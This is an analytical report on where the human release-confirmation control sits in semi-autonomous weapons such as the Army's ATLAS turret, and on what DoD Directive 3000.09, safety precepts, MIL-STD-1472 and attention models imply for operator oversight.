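# Human confirmation of weapons release: where the control sits and what the operator is watching

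## What the operator confirms, and the places a confirmation control can sit

Some weapons do much of their own aiming. A sensor and a computer find something that looks like a target, track it and point the gun at it, but the weapon does not fire until a person permits the shot. That permission is the release confirmation, and the trigger, switch, key or on-screen button used to give it is the confirmation control. The operator often cannot see the target directly and watches it in a sensor feed (live video or another sensor picture), perhaps from inside an armoured vehicle or from a control station a kilometre away. Designers therefore have to decide where to put the control relative to the picture, and their choice may affect how well the operator checks the target before firing.

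The feed an operator watches and the control used to confirm a release are both parts of the human–machine interface. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists control panels with buttons, dashboards and touchscreens among the interface's components. Puscas treats the interface as critical to human control because it lets an operator watch what a system is doing and override it.

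### One engagement, step by step

US Army crews learn to fire on a target in five steps: detect, identify, decide, engage and assess. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes crews learning this sequence for a trial of a robotic gun vehicle. A newer Army circular uses the name "direct fire kill chain". According to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, its purpose is to bring fire quickly onto a confirmed threat while reducing collateral damage and fratricide (fire on one's own side).

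A prototype that the Army showed to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in October 2020 put machinery into most of these steps. The Army called it ATLAS, short for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System. Detection belonged to the machine. As C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes it, an infrared sensor on the turret scanned constantly, and a machine learning algorithm picked possible threats out of its pictures. Close-ups of those threats lined up down the left side of a touchscreen, while the main part of the screen showed whatever the gun was pointing at. (Army researchers have also been working to bring aided recognition to small drones, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.)

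The algorithm listed possible threats, and the operator had to judge whether each one was a threat. When a reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tried the system, the list included dummies of enemy soldiers and vehicles, plus a real pick-up truck. Listing the truck was harmless on a gunnery range, but many civilians elsewhere drive pick-ups, and an image match does not show who is driving.

In the decision step, the operator tapped one of the close-ups. The turret aimed its 50mm cannon at the centre of the object, and the software recommended ammunition, such as a burst of airbursting shells for infantry or a single armour-piercing round for a vehicle. The operator could accept the recommendation, change the settings or break off. The operator accepted by pulling the trigger, which is the engage step and confirms release. The reporter could aim the gun but not fire it, because the Army had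 disabled the firing button for visitors. Assessment means judging what the shot did. After destroying a target, an ATLAS operator could touch the next close-up and begin again.

In the M1 Abrams tank, the crew does nearly all of this by hand. The commander scans and chooses a target. The gunner then puts the crosshairs on it, chooses between cannon and machine gun, tells the ballistic computer which ammunition is in use, measures the range with a laser and fires. Breaking Defense reports that the gunner works the switches by feel to avoid looking away from the sight. According to an Army demonstration video, an ATLAS operator could engage three targets in the time a crew now needs for one, though officials would not say how much faster the system was. ATLAS saves time by removing manual work, but the gunner also spends that time looking at the target. With ATLAS, most of what remains for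 the operator is judgement, and the procedure no longer includes any time for it.

### Selecting, arming and confirming release

ATLAS, as the Army showed it, fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in weapons. Once activated, such a system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets with no further input after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets, provided that the operator keeps control over selecting them. Puscas similarly argues that a system is not autonomous as such if it uses machine learning to work out what a target is but leaves a person to decide whether to engage.

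The Department of Defense defines selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. People often confuse selection with arming and with release confirmation, and a single system can make the three hard to distinguish. In ATLAS, for example, tapping a close-up may be selection, but it also brings the object into the main view, so an operator might tap only to get a better look. The operator may not judge that the object is one to attack until pulling the trigger, in which case the trigger pull is both selection and release.

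One selection can also cover many objects. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of targets that a person has chosen. Each submunition then finds its own armoured vehicle. One release confirmation covers them all, without anyone having to look at each vehicle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original selection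 still covers each of them. The directive's wording may also change, since a White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Arming is the earlier, separate step that makes a weapon able to fire, and it is not tied to a particular target. The reporter at Aberdeen switched off the safety before tapping anything. The gunner's hand grip on the robotic gun vehicle had an arming switch as well as the trigger. Arming guards against unintended shots. It does not show that anyone has looked at the target, since a weapon can stay armed while the operator considers several targets in turn.

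Release confirmation permits the weapon to fire at a specific target, immediately or shortly afterwards. CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses a target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. This distinction suits missiles and bombs well, but it suits a turret like ATLAS less well because the sensor and algorithm are running before anyone has chosen a target. For such a turret, the trigger pull has to be treated as the activation.

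### Permission and timing

An operator can permit a shot without choosing the moment it is fired. The Department of Defense includes "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform itself, and computed bomb release in combat aircraft is a familiar example. The pilot marks the target, flies towards it and holds down the release button. The computer works out the point from which the bomb will hit, and releases it when the aircraft gets there. A contributor to *CCRP release parameters*, a thread on a flight-simulator forum, recalls learning to think of the button as "the consent button". The phrase fits the mechanism, though such a forum is a weak source for how air forces train their pilots.

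The gap between permission and release may last several seconds. The operator has reason to keep watching throughout, because a target that was acceptable when the button was pressed may no longer be acceptable when the bomb leaves the aircraft. If the operator must hold the control down, letting go can withdraw the permission. Permission given by a single tap on a screen cannot be withdrawn unless the designers add a separate way to cancel. With a gun that fires the instant the trigger moves, there is almost no gap, so the operator has to take a last look before pressing the trigger.

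### Consent and exception

Release confirmation is a form of management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Military writers usually describe the human as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second. CNAS cites Patriot and Aegis, the American army and navy air defence systems, as on-the-loop weapons. Their automatic modes exist because a large raid would overwhelm human operators. The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a dead radio link, because the weapon then fires under management by exception but not under management by consent.

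*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, most often because it gave pilots control. High time pressure, high workload and tasks of low criticality shifted their preference towards management by exception. About 78% recalled an occasion when automation had surprised them. These were civilians answering questions about flying, and firing a weapon is not a low-criticality task. But time pressure and high workload are common in combat, so they probably shift soldiers' preferences somewhat too.

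*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a rule. The same hardware can often work with or without a confirmation step. Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. If so, the Altius is semi-autonomous in practice because of a confirmation step that its makers or users could remove.

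### Split authority

Confirmation can also require two people. In the Wingman programme, a crew of five in a command vehicle operated a second, uncrewed vehicle that carried the gun. The software detected possible targets in the weapon's field of view, tracked the ones that a user had picked and kept the gun trained on them. Schaefer and colleagues report that the vehicle commander authorised the engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger. Both identified the target from sensor feeds on separate displays, and for safety only the gunner could move the gun.

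The gunner thus fired on the commander's judgement. In an arrangement like this, the position of the trigger matters mainly to the gunner, and the commander depends far more on the quality of the feed. Having a second person is a safeguard only if both people check the target. A gunner who takes the commander's order as proof that the target is a good one adds no check. In 2020 Breaking Defense reported that the Army hoped to use AI to merge the commander's and gunner's roles in its programme for the next generation of combat vehicles. The reporter doubted that this was wise, because sorting through all the incoming feeds might be a full-time job for somebody else.

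### Four places for the control

Whoever holds it, the confirmation control can sit in one of four places relative to the feed.

| Placement | What the operator does | Where the eyes go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the hand grip | Squeezes a trigger or presses a button on a handle or joystick | They can stay on the feed, once the operator knows the grip by touch |
| On the video itself | Touches the target, or a button that lies over the picture | They stay on the feed, though a finger or the button may hide part of it |
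| Beside the video | Presses a key or on-screen button at the edge of the picture | They make a short move away from the target |
| On a separate panel or screen | Reaches for a switch on a console, or uses a second display | They leave the feed |

A control can be close to the feed in physical distance or in how little the operator has to look away to use it. A grip may be half a metre from the screen, but an operator who knows it by touch doesn't need to look at it, as with the Abrams gunner's switches. A flat touchscreen button is hard to find by touch, so the operator generally has to look at it, which takes their eyes off the target least when both are in the same part of the screen. One weapon may also mix placements. ATLAS had target close-ups beside the gun's view, ammunition and camera settings around the edges, and a video-game-style controller. Breaking Defense describes its firing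 control as a button, while C4ISRNET describes it as a trigger. Any comparison between systems has to focus on the control that releases the shot and exclude taps that only aim.

The argument for a close control is that the scene can change in the last second. If a civilian walks into view or a soldier raises his hands, an operator who has glanced down to find a switch may miss it.

This closeness also removes some effort that may have been useful. With a trigger already under the finger, or a button lying on top of the target, confirming is quick, and after enough repetitions the operator may press out of habit when a marked target appears, with very little thought. The operator may also confirm by accident, when the vehicle jolts and a hand tightens on the grip, or when a touch meant for the camera lands on the wrong button. Wherever the control sits, asking for approval does not guarantee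 a check. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports a study of 30 pilots, who often missed conflicts in what the automation proposed to do, especially under time pressure. A control on a separate panel slows the operator down and is harder to hit by mistake. But the delay helps only if the operator uses it to check the target, and the operator spends part of it looking at the switch.

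## What military directives and engineering standards require

Three American documents are relevant to this choice. A Pentagon directive sets policy for autonomy in weapons, a safety guide advises engineers who build uncrewed systems, and a human engineering standard covers the layout of military equipment in general, including radios and engine gauges as well as weapons. Only the standard directly addresses where a control should sit relative to a display.

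### The interface clauses of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the interface of any semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These requirements are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets.

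In 2023 the department added an example to the condition about understanding, in which the interface clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This is probably the most useful clause in the directive for release confirmation. An ATLAS operator has to know that tapping a close-up turns the turret and does not fire the gun. A pilot holding down a bomb-release button has to know that the computer will time the release. Operators who misunderstand what the system will do may permit a shot while believing they are only aiming, or press again because nothing seems to have happened.

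The directive's other conditions are less specific. It does not list what status feedback must include, though this would sensibly cover whether the weapon is armed, which object it is tracking and whether it already has permission to fire. The deactivation control could be a button beside the video, a switch on another console or a menu entry. Any of these would comply if the procedure was clear and operators had learned it, as would any of the four placements for the confirmation control.

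These clauses fall under a general rule that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness in 2016 as deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. This argument has some merit, since a rule written for a tank gun would poorly suit a ship under missile attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the text does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides, and prefers "meaningful human control", which is also disputed. The lack of a definition is a practical problem for engineers, who can test whether operators notice a civilian walking into the picture before they fire, but cannot test whether the level of judgment is appropriate until somebody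 decides what would count as too little.

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Human Rights Watch fears that this definition is narrower than the 2012 one, which covered force "resulting in damage", and that it could leave out harm to people or objects near the target. The current definition does include unacceptable collateral damage, which partly addresses this concern. It also plainly covers an accidental press of the release control. A harder question for release confirmation is whether it covers an operator who mistakes a farmer's pick-up for an enemy vehicle and fires on purpose, since that operator did intend to hit the truck.

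How closely anyone checks the interface depends on how the Pentagon classifies the weapon. Before the services field most autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. Human Rights Watch notes that, as late as 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. The services must still design these weapons' interfaces to the same three conditions and test the weapons realistically. But the exemption depends only on an operator selecting the targets, so a turret can qualify even if its operator has half a second and a blurred picture.

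### When the link to the operator fails

The previous version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained a rule on lost communications that the 2023 text lacks. If the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. An operator cannot refuse a shot without a link, and under the rule the lack of a refusal did not count as permission. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target selected earlier, although by then the operator might be unable to see the target or call off the attack.

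Dropping the rule probably allowed little that was forbidden before. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would no longer be semi-autonomous, so in most cases it would need senior approval. The 2023 text also requires a weapon to stay within the time, area and other limits that its operator intended or, if it cannot, to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Still, an engineer could test the old rule by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. The remaining protection depends more on somebody classifying the weapon correctly.

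### The revision due in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive and also requires a review every year. The deadline for the update passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the current version.

The memorandum contains no instructions about interfaces. It calls for "controllability" in all AI systems that the national security agencies adopt, and defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Management by exception would satisfy that definition, since a supervisor who can stop the machine is monitoring and correcting it. The memorandum therefore offers no support for protecting prior consent in the update.

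A department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, described the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. This is not very accurate, because American policy, as Horowitz noted, has no such rule. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision as an official, was less concerned about the update but thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law. The Senate's defence bill, as it stood that June, would have barred the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive uses but does not define.

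The definition of an autonomous weapon affects what the directive requires of human confirmation. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that an autonomous weapon is any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands munitions. Suppose that such software merges the sensor feeds, ranks the targets and sends a drone to each one, and that the drone's operator then presses a button to attack what is on the screen. The operator has confirmed the release, but the software did most of the choosing before the operator looked. The wider definition would bring the software under the directive, and the screen on which a commander approves a list of targets would then have to meet the interface conditions too. The proposed definition is hard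 to limit, because it would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, and that might cover planning tools that nobody now treats as weapons.

Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, wants to tighten the directive's definitions without overhauling it. He asks in particular how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and recommend courses of action to commanders. The current wording also allows a weapon with a removable confirmation step, like the one on the Altius, to count as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. None of these proposals addresses the control itself or what the operator should be able to see when using it.

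### Consent, arming and abort in the 2021 safety guide

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives more detail on the firing step. It consists of 36 short precepts, nine for managing a programme, twelve for operating a system and fifteen for designing one. The precepts are advisory, and a programme may depart from one if it records its reasons and the official responsible for the risk approves. The guide is not intended as comprehensive advice on human systems integration, the discipline of fitting equipment to its users. It refers designers to other human factors guidance for the look, feel and timeliness of override and abort controls.

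The guide lists "inadvertent firing or release of weapons" and firing on unintended targets as separate mishaps. A cover over the trigger helps prevent an inadvertent shot, but it doesn't help an operator who deliberately fires at the wrong vehicle because they needed a better picture or more time.

Operational precept 8 (OSP-8) is the closest the guide comes to a rule on release confirmation. Weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity" together with preset criteria that the operator has established or verified. A control entity can be a person or software, so software may give the final permission if a person has fixed the conditions beforehand, such as a location, a time, an event or the system's successful change from one state to another. The precept's explanatory table states a preference for human command over firing and gives two examples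 of consent. In one, an uncrewed vehicle launches and a person permits it to fire later. In the other, the launch itself counts as authorisation to engage.

The launch example is a very loose form of confirmation, because a person who gives permission at launch may have no sensor feed of the target at all. In that case, the location of the button hardly matters. The table limits the use of launch permission by requiring that the weapon either fit paragraph 4.c of the 2012 directive, which contained the rule on lost communications, or pass a senior review. But the department cancelled that directive when it issued the 2023 one, so an engineer who follows the reference today will find a superseded text.

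Consent can also take the form of what the guide calls a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or a piece of software can review what the system plans to do. In a semi-autonomous system the reviewer gives or withholds approval, and in a supervised autonomous system the reviewer decides whether to step in. The checkpoint is a response to machine learning, whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict or test. They can, however, test a simple gate placed after the learned part. If the gate is ordinary software with fixed rules, they can verify that no firing command gets through without approval. The Department of Defense cites a similar standard for uncrewed aircraft, in which a trusted monitor watches a complex function and recovery routines are ready to take over from it.

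The operator at the gate, however, is not deterministic. Tests can show that the gate stays shut until the operator presses the button, but they cannot show in the same way that the operator looked first. The guide also suggests that a checkpoint should confirm that the software is making decisions at a tempo compatible with good execution of the task, but that tempo may still be too fast for someone studying video.

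OSP-4 advises crews to load and energise weapons as late as possible in the sequence, to limit how long people are near a weapon in a dangerous state. This is already standard practice for crewed systems. The guide treats "weapons armed" as an unsafe state during transport but a safe one, "except to the enemy", while engaging a target. A related precept is to treat the system as unsafe until somebody has verified that it is safe.

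Late arming brings arming and release close together in time, and with practice an operator may run them into one movement. The precept's table does not discuss what this means for the layout of the controls. If both switches are under the same hand and work the same way, the arming step probably adds little protection against a slip. It protects better if it requires a different movement or the other hand. Experiments would be needed to show whether it also makes the operator reconsider.

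The broad aim of design precept 4 (DSP-4) is to prevent the unintended release or firing of any weapon, lethal or not, and of any other hazardous energy. Other precepts help make that aim specific. Under DSP-2, the system should carry out only commands that are valid in its current mode. It should reject an invalid command, report it and fall back on a preset action, which may be to do nothing. DSP-1 includes a warning against false status displays, which matter because an operator who wrongly believes that a weapon is safe may press its buttons freely. DSP-10 aims to keep single failures from causing serious risks. Together, these precepts imply that if an operator presses a confirmation control while the weapon is unarmed, or before anyone has selected a target, the system should fire nothing and show the operator why.

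DSP-8 calls for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state. OSP-10 adds that the operator should be able to use it wherever that is appropriate and feasible. The Department of Defense advises keeping this function separate from the AI software, perhaps with its own command path, so that one fault cannot disable both. After the operator has confirmed, an abort may still prevent a strike by a drone on its way to a target, but with a gun it can stop only the next round.

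Precept DSP-15 recommends common controls and status displays for similar functions, such as manual override and ending a mission, which should help soldiers who move between systems. Precept OSP-6 comes closest to a rule on where to place controls. Its table gives, as an example of good practice, engage and fire controls that are separate from other controls and that AI does not operate. It also advises keeping the controls for different mission phases separate and easy to tell apart. A touchscreen on which the same tap zooms the camera, selects a target and fires would fit that advice poorly.

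### Placement in the human engineering standard

The rules on position come from revision F of MIL-STD-1472, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999). The department has since replaced that revision and issued revision H in 2020, so a designer has to check each rule below against the newer text before relying on it.

A control should sit next to its display, normally below it or to the right, and the operator's hand should not cover the display while using the control. Most people reach with the right hand, which stays clear of the display when it comes from below or from the right. By this rule, a release button should sit just outside the video rather than over it.

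Designers should also group controls by function and arrange them in their order of use. For a turret like ATLAS, that would put target selection, ammunition choice and release in a row or column, with release last. This suits a trained operator, whose hand moves along the row as the engagement proceeds. The arrangement is harder to reconcile with OSP-6, because it puts the firing control beside the controls the operator uses just before firing.

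Emergency controls and displays must be where the operator can see and reach them with the least delay. The standard's measure is a 30-degree cone around the normal line of sight. If that is the full angle of the cone, it covers a circle about 38 centimetres across on a screen 70 centimetres away, so a warning at the edge of a moderate-sized video picture would still fall inside it. Abort is an emergency action and release is not, so the case for placing the abort control beside the video feed is at least as strong as the case for placing the release control there. Putting both there creates a new hazard, because an operator in a hurry may press the wrong one.

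Designers have to protect controls against accidental use. A guard may be a hinged cover, a recess that keeps a sleeve from catching on the control, or a lock that the operator has to release with an extra movement. A guard takes time to open, and on a weapon it also distracts the operator if they must look down to open it.

| Placement | What the rules favour | What the rules count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
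| On the hand grip | The hand stays clear of the picture | A jolt can close the hand, so the trigger needs a guard or a separate arming step |
| On the video itself | The link between control and target is obvious | The finger covers the display, and a touch meant to aim may fire |
| Beside the video | The control is next to its display and covers nothing | Other buttons are close by, and a flat screen has no room for a physical cover |
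| On a separate panel | The control is easy to guard and to keep apart from others | It may be far from the display it belongs to |

### Dedicated switches and software buttons

The standard has many headings for knobs, levers and other physical controls, and a shorter part on what it calls the user-computer interface. This was partly deliberate. In the foreword, the Department of Defense explains that the software part offers only basic criteria because anything more would limit designers, who need flexibility. It refers them to handbooks and style guides for the rest. This was reasonable in 1999, but it left the written rules least detailed for on-screen buttons, which now carry many of the functions that used to have a switch.

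A dedicated switch does one thing and stays where it is, and the designer can put a cover over it or make it stiff. A software button may move when a menu opens or an update rearranges the screen. The 2023 directive requires the services to test later changes to a system to ensure that the changes do not degrade critical safety features. But a button that has moved two centimetres could pass a software test and still cause an operator who learned the old layout to make a mistake.

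A software button can carry a label that names the target and the ammunition, which a metal switch cannot easily do. This supports the directive's condition that operators should understand what the system is about to do. The button can also disappear or turn grey while the weapon is unarmed. Similarly, an electrical interlock can prevent a metal switch from working until another switch is on, but the operator may need a separate light to know whether a press will have any effect.

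The stricter design gives arming and release separate switches and keeps software out of the path between the release switch and the weapon, so a fault in the touchscreen or in the program that draws its buttons could not fire the gun. This is feasible for a turret on the operator's own vehicle, at least for the last connection in the firing circuit. It is only partly feasible for a drone, because the control station has to send the command by radio and software handles the message at both ends. At the drone's control station, a separate switch still protects against a stray touch, but checks on the message and the gate on board the drone have to protect against a false command. The directive lets the designer choose between a switch and a touchscreen button.

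### Where the rules pull apart

A control layout can follow every rule on position and still fail DSP-4. For example, the operator of a remotely operated turret might watch the feed on a touchscreen, with the release button just outside the right edge of the picture. The button is next to its display, and pressing it doesn't put the operator's hand over the target. It is grouped with the gun controls and, following the order of use, comes directly after the ammunition button, a finger's width away. If the vehicle crosses a ditch as the operator reaches for the ammunition button, their finger can land on the release button instead and fire the gun.

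Each fix has a drawback. Moving the button to a far corner reduces the risk of a slip but takes the operator's eyes off the target. A second "Are you sure?" button stops a single stray touch, but operators will soon learn to tap twice if it appears in the same spot, and they have to look for it if it appears elsewhere. A covered switch mounted just below the screen works better because it is near the picture and hard to press by accident. However, lifting the cover takes time, and an operator who lifts it early and leaves it up loses the protection for the rest of the engagement.

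The safety guide ranks such repairs in an order taken from the military's general standard on system safety. Removing the hazard through the choice of design comes first, followed by altering the design to reduce the risk, adding protective features, and adding warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last, so telling the turret's operators to be careful would be the weakest answer. But the ranking only compares ways of dealing with one hazard. Moving the release button reduces the risk of an accidental shot and may raise the risk that the operator misses a child running into the picture. To weigh these risks against each other, the designer would need to know how much an operator misses while glancing away from the feed.

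## What models of visual attention predict about placement

How much an operator misses while glancing away depends on how far the eyes travel, how readily they return and how long the hand takes to reach the control. Psychologists have developed models of all three, but in laboratories and aircraft cockpits rather than at weapon stations. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens worked on two of them. SEEV predicts where people look, and the proximity compatibility principle is a rule about which displays to group together. Fitts's law predicts how long a hand takes to reach a target.

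### Where the eyes go

SEEV is short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, a paper that Wickens co-wrote, built the model into a NASA program that simulates crews at their workstations. Their formula is:

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person attends to an "area of interest", such as a dial, a window or a video feed. The capital letters on the right stand for properties of the display or its surroundings. The lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each property affects where the person looks.

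| Term | Meaning | Score in the NASA program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience (S) | How strongly an event catches the eye | From 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for repeated flashing |
| Effort (EF) | The work of moving attention there from wherever the eyes are now | The visual angle divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy (EX) | How often the person expects something to happen there | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, from "none" to "high" |
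| Value (V) | How much it matters to see what happens there | The importance of each task times the area's relevance to it, added up over the tasks |

In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and the front window's relevance to that task is 0.6. The product of these numbers, plus a small contribution from holding speed and heading, gives the window a value of 0.5.

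Effort is the only term that counts against looking. Suppose an operator has just looked at a switch panel and may or may not look back at the feed. Every weight is 1, and the panel has low expectancy and low value, for a total of 0.67. The feed has low expectancy because the street has been quiet, and moderate value because the operator thinks the target is already checked. If the feed is 3 degrees away, its effort is 0.03 and its total is 0.97, so the operator looks back at it. At 36 degrees, the effort is 0.4 and the total falls to 0.60, so the operator keeps looking at the panel. These numbers are invented, and the totals are scores for comparison, not probabilities. With a higher value for the feed, the operator would look back at either distance. Distance is therefore most likely to matter when little is moving and the operator believes the checking is over, which may well describe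 the moment before a release.

An operator who has watched hundreds of empty streets has almost no expectancy that a child will run into the picture, and will keep watching the places where one might appear only if seeing the child has a high value. A flashing box around the target adds salience in the wrong place, because it draws the operator's eyes away from the rest of the street.

The model fits pilots' scanning well. In *Attentional models of multitask pilot performance using advanced display technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues report that an early version accounted for 94% of the variance in the scanning of 12 pilots in a flight simulator. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports 75% for an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. Both figures concern how pilots divided their time among instruments, which is easier to predict than where an operator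 will be looking in a given second.

### Which displays belong together

Under the proximity compatibility principle, displays that people use for the same task or mental operation should be close together (Wickens and Carswell, *Proximity compatibility principle*, 1995). When a task requires attention to a single source, the principle also calls for keeping other information further away, because overlaying it adds clutter (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, *Information Access Effort*, 2022).

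A release confirmation involves both kinds of task. The operator has to connect the picture with the label on the tracked object, the arming state and the chosen ammunition, so those should be near the target. The operator also has to search the scene for anyone who should not be there, so nothing should cover the scene. A strip of text along the edge of the video would serve both needs reasonably well.

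Wickens's proximity compatibility principle is about displays and does not settle where a control should go. *Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles*, a study of engineering software, treats controls under a separate principle, which says they should be arranged and handled in ways that make them easy to tell apart. (The adjacency rule in MIL-STD-1472, by contrast, covers controls directly.) Wickens's principle can therefore justify putting an "armed" sign beside the target, but it is a poor argument for putting the firing button there. A touchscreen button is both a sign and a control, whereas with a trigger on a grip, the designer can put the sign near the picture and leave the control in the operator's hand.

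The principle rests partly on the effort of moving the eyes, which Warden and colleagues divide into zones. Two sources within about 3 degrees of each other need no eye movement. Eye movement alone is enough up to about 20 to 25 degrees, and beyond that the head has to turn. The theory predicts that performance gets worse as the sources move farther apart, most steeply once the head has to turn. In their own test with a headset, though, students answered questions about numbers up to 50 degrees away no more slowly than about numbers 2 degrees away, apparently because turning the head brought the number quickly into sharp view.

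This is a reason not to assume that a wide separation must be slow. It is less reassuring for a weapon, because the test timed students only until they answered and left out the return to the starting point. The students also had their fingers near the keys and did not have to reach for anything.

### How long the hand takes

In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, Fitts (1954) had 16 students tap a stylus back and forth between two metal plates, and varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. He measured the difficulty of each movement in bits, as log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance and W is the width of the plate. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Over most of the range, the students kept a fairly steady rate of about 10 bits per second. They took 0.212 seconds to reach a one-inch plate from 2 inches away and 0.481 seconds from 16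 inches, so eight times the distance took a little over twice as long.

The equation that engineers now use to predict movement time does not appear in that paper, as MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, points out. It is:

time = a + b × difficulty

Here a is a fixed time in seconds and b is the number of seconds per bit. MacKenzie measures difficulty as log₂(A/W + 1), which fits the data better than Fitts's version and cannot fall below zero when the hand is close to the target.

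### A worked example

In this illustrative example, which does not describe any real weapon, an operator sits 70 cm from a screen and watches one point in the video. A release button 2 cm wide is either 4 cm (about 3 degrees) or 50 cm (about 36 degrees) from that point. The hand starts at the watched point, and the reach takes 0.1 s + 0.15 s × log₂(distance/width + 1).

The near button has a difficulty of log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, and takes 0.34 seconds to reach. The far button has a difficulty of log₂(26), or 4.70 bits, and takes 0.81 seconds. The slope of 0.15 seconds per bit is close to what MacKenzie measured for people tapping a phone on a desk (6.85 bits per second, or 0.146 seconds per bit). Fitts's students took about a third less time than this formula gives for the same distances and widths, so the estimates leave some allowance for gloves and a moving vehicle.

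Moving the eyes also takes time. We assume each gaze shift takes 0.25 seconds and a person in the scene walks at 1.4 metres per second.

| | Switch under the finger | Button 4 cm away | Button 50 cm away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | 0.10 s | 0.34 s | 0.81 s |
| Gaze out and back | None | 0 to 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Eyes off the target | None | 0 to 0.84 s | 1.31 s |
| Distance walked unseen | None | 0 to 1.2 m | 1.8 m |

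With the far button, a person could walk 1.8 metres into the scene before the operator looked back, far enough to step out from behind a parked car into the line of fire. The operator would already have pressed the button by then, so they would see the person too late to stop the first shot.

The prediction for the near button is a range because the button lies about where eye movements start to become necessary. Some operators could press it while still looking at the target, and they would see anyone who moved there. Even when an operator looks straight at the button, the target is only 3 degrees from the centre of vision, where much is still visible.

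The far figure could be too high or too low. It assumes that the operator moves the eyes first and then the hand, and the total time is shorter if both start together. But Wickens and colleagues' cockpit model fit best with two fixations per second, and allowing half a second for each gaze shift would raise the time to 1.81 seconds and the distance to 2.5 metres.

"Unseen" is also a little too strong, because SEEV counts only what falls in the sharp centre of vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this limitation by having 33 students watch six moving dials. The students spread their attention less effectively when the researchers blanked out everything except the area around the point of gaze, so peripheral vision had evidently been helping them notice movement. An operator might therefore notice a man running across the video from 36 degrees away,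 but might not notice a small figure in a grainy infrared picture.

When the switch is already under the operator's finger, the distance is zero, so the difficulty is zero bits and only the fixed 0.1 seconds remains. The operator can keep watching the target during that time if they know the switch by touch. An operator who rests a finger on a distant panel also has almost no reach, but loses sight of the target if they look down to check which switch the finger is on.

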